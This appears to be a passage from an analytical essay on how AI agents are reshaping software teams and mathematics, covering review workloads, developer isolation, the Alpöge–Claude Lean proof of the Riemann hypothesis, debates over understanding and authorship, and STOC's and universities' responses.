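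Even with automatic checks, a team may need to limit how much work its agents produce. Suppose five developers each have agents that complete eight changes a day, and a person needs 30 minutes to review each change. The team has 20 hours of reviewing a day, or four hours per developer. It could bar developers from starting another agent while more than ten changes are waiting for review. Agents would sometimes sit idle, but reviewers would have less reason to skim.

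### Loneliness and what colleagues learn from each other

None of the five features covers contact with colleagues, so a job can score well and still be lonely. Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork teams, said that working with agents "could start being a lonely experience" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees' work a 'lonely experience'*). Anthropic introduced hackathons, where staff build things together, and lunches, where they watch each other use Claude Code. Fung considered both successful but gave no measurements.

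An Anthropic spokesperson called the lunches an evolution of pair programming, in which two developers work together on the same problem. Pairs now increasingly meet to see how a colleague uses the tools. Fung reported learning something every time, and a junior developer might learn a lot about directing agents this way. But in traditional pairing, a second person also gets to know the code, and a junior gets comments on their own solution. The lunches could relieve loneliness without replacing either benefit. Anthropic could test this by introducing them in randomly chosen teams first, then comparing those teams with the others on how connected people feel and how well they can explain each other's code.

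Training may need more than an occasional lunch session. Two of Stolze and Strässle's interviewees doubted that less experienced developers could keep up oversight that depends on judging a system's design. A company could help these developers learn by giving each one a small feature to own and having a senior colleague approve it and explain what they would have done differently.

Meta responded to low morale without changing much about the work itself. Members of its 6,500-person Applied AI team, who work on improving the company's models, complained of menial tasks and little contact with colleagues. Rogelberg reports that the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, admitted the company had undermined their trust that it would value their expertise and help them advance. Meta's promised remedies included better kitchens and more money for travel and social events. These might reduce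 isolation but would not make menial tasks more varied. The complaints also followed a reorganisation and 8,000 layoffs, so they can't be blamed on AI alone.

One Anthropic employee described feeling that "nothing I do matters" when everything works, and realising when everything breaks that they have lost track of their own work. In the model's terms, the agents have reduced the significance of this person's own contribution and the feedback from it, a problem that social events would not solve either.

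Companies may also need to fit jobs to individuals. In *AI & Humans*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) advise managers to give experienced people the roles that need context and judgement, and to have everyone write hand-offs that a colleague or an agent could follow. They also recommend measuring how each person performs with AI, citing medical imaging research in which AI improved some doctors' diagnoses and worsened others'. This is management advice, not evidence from redesigned jobs. But individual results would be a better basis for promotion than lines of AI-generated code, which Meta reportedly uses.

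### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs.

According to Alpöge, the lead shifted towards Claude during the work. Alpöge had hoped to attempt the problem since student days and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. After seeing two different ideas work together in a simplified setting, Alpöge steered Claude towards a comparable situation in the full problem. Claude then supplied steps that amazed Alpöge, some of which used mathematics Alpöge had not mastered. In Alpöge's words, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge made the main planning decision, to prove this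 theorem, and at first also guided the approach, but by the end Claude was making many of the important execution decisions.

Alpöge released only the Lean version, which has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, because a full written proof would have been enormous and unreadable. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four computer checks that finished the next day without errors. Rubinstein also explains why the theorems written in Lean match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. This matters because, as Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, a flawless check is of little use if somebody has encoded the wrong theorem.

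Explaining the proof is taking longer than checking it. By November 22, Rubinstein had written a 265-page working guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, but it still relied on 13 statements that it did not itself fully prove. Alpöge also plans to understand the argument properly, simplify it, speak about it and write it up.

The case does not establish that Claude needed Alpöge's guidance. Earlier in 2026, Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked, although Anthropic reports that the attempt produced a new result on a related problem. The model, the time spent and the ideas already available may also have differed between the two attempts, so Alpöge's guidance may not explain the later success. People are also more likely to publicise a collaboration that proves a famous theorem than one in which an expert steered the AI in the wrong direction. To measure the value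 of guidance, researchers would have to give the same model many open problems, with and without an expert, and count failures as well as successes.

### Whether understanding is the goal

Two months before Alpöge's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned that AI companies were harming the subject by using its problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems but regard solving a problem as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

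Their argument depends on what mathematicians used to gain from working on a problem besides the answer. Someone who solved a famous problem usually had to find new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems mainly to develop their skills. When AI produces the answer directly, a mathematician can get the result without that learning, much like the developers who finished a task with AI and then did poorly on the quiz. The medallists add that companies rush to announce results, which leaves no time to identify the new methods or credit earlier work.

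On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people still understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for much of her career. She found the paper impossible to read without AI, and used OpenAI's Astra to piece together claims scattered through it.

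That example also slightly weakens the medallists' case, because AI helped with understanding the proof as well as producing it. According to Gasarch, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the same proof and got one. Poor exposition may be a temporary problem, though someone still has to study even a clear text.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind objects that what counts as understanding has always changed. Nguyen cites the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Interpreting what an AI system produces may likewise take many mathematicians. This is a good answer to anyone who expects one person to understand every proof, but it does not explain how enough students will learn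 to interpret AI output.

In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), András Juhász of Oxford wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but does not want problems left unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. Juhász admits sharing other mathematicians' fear for their jobs, but warns against confusing that fear with the purpose of research.

The job characteristics model helps separate the two concerns. A mathematician who uses AI to explore a question of their own may gain variety and faster feedback without losing autonomy. Like the developer with the queue, a mathematician who spends years explaining proofs that a company chose to produce has less autonomy and task identity, even if the explanations are valuable.

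### Whether AI can be an author

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, treats authorship as both credit for a discovery and responsibility for its correctness. When people found and checked their own proofs, one list of authors could cover both.

For the result that preceded the Riemann proof, Claude volunteered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined the work and how it related to earlier research. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, published before Alpöge's proof, describes the paper as written by an unreleased version of Claude.

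*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) argues that AI agents do not qualify as authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. The scientists who use them should oversee them, disclose what the agents did and answer questions about the research. This gives readers someone to hold responsible, but an author list with only human names can credit people with ideas they did not have. Listing Claude as an author describes the discovery more accurately but leaves open who must respond if somebody finds an error.

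The two sides are partly answering different questions. A paper could address both by naming the people responsible for it and separately stating who or what found each main idea. That would not settle who deserves a prize or a job. It also relies on people disclosing honestly, which is harder to count on once their careers depend on what they disclose.

### STOC's rules for papers and talks

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 because people can now write papers on important problems without understanding them. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, its organisers worried about the number of submissions, their quality, and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but STOC asks both to disclose how they used it. Each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are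 public and carry their authors' names. Every listed author must be human and take responsibility for the submission.

Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains the main ideas. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. That gives authors a strong reason to learn their proof. But reviewers could also reject a deserving paper because the author presenting it is shy or less fluent in English. And an author can rehearse a script that AI wrote, because nobody can interrupt a recording to ask a question.

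The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. STOC lists 1,665. If three people review each paper, that is about 50 reviews for each of the committee's 99 members, compared with 24 for 800 papers, although outside reviewers can share the load. There might have been even more papers without the limit on each author, but such a limit cannot cap the total when many more people can write papers.

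STOC's organisers call the rules experiments and plan to learn from them. At least for accepted papers, they could compare reviewers' ratings of the videos with how well the authors answer questions at the conference. FOCS, another major theory conference, is still consulting researchers. *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) asks them which of the conference's traditional goals should remain priorities, from selecting the best papers to introducing young people to the field.

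### How universities judge candidates

AI has made paper counts an even worse way to choose researchers. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) endorses a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, with no limit on earlier ones. Committees would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example in a chalk talk, where they explain the mathematics at a board and take questions.

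Other evidence about a candidate has become less informative. Theory papers list authors alphabetically, which hides who did what. Fortnow expects people to write AI disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once committees use them to judge candidates. He also notes that many recommendation letters now seem to be written by AI. A live explanation is harder to outsource, but a candidate could study an AI's proof until they knew it thoroughly, so a committee that uses this test rewards understanding whether or not the candidate found the proof.

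The proposal may favour established researchers. Someone with ten papers from before July 2026 can submit all of them plus three new ones, while a student who started later can submit only three. This advantage will take several years to fade, and new researchers will be looking for their first jobs during that time. Canonne (2026), in *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, argues that senior academics have a duty of care to people in this position and should be working out a plan for them.

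*The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, by Huiberts, reports that some European institutions and funding agencies already ask applicants for a small selection of papers to judge closely, often three. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for such a selection, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. AI gives universities another reason to adopt this practice, but not every university that adopts it does so because of AI.

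Some universities also want candidates who will use AI. *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026) describes searches, launched during a hiring freeze, for scientists who will apply AI in their work. Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) advises candidates for theory jobs to discuss AI in both their research and teaching statements. A department may want someone who can both get results with AI and explain them without it.

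### What people do when a machine can check the result

In both fields, AI has made work easier to produce and harder for people to read in full. Software teams have responded mostly by adding automatic checks and reorganising human review. The theorists are emphasising explanation more, partly because a computer can already check a formal proof more reliably than a reviewer can. If AI also finds most proofs, mathematicians' standing may come to depend on choosing worthwhile problems, explaining the results and taking responsibility for them.

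Developers may not follow the same path, because they still have to find the requirements that no test covers. Customers also pay for working software and seldom ask for an explanation until it breaks, while much of what mathematicians want from a proof is the explanation. A company therefore has less reason than a mathematics department to reward someone who understands the work but does not speed it up.

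AI may also take over some of the mathematicians' remaining tasks. Claude has already produced a clearer version of a difficult proof, and future models may be better at suggesting problems. But people will remain accountable for the work as long as conferences, universities and employers require it. These institutions can decide who is accountable, but they also have to give that person enough time and training to understand the work.
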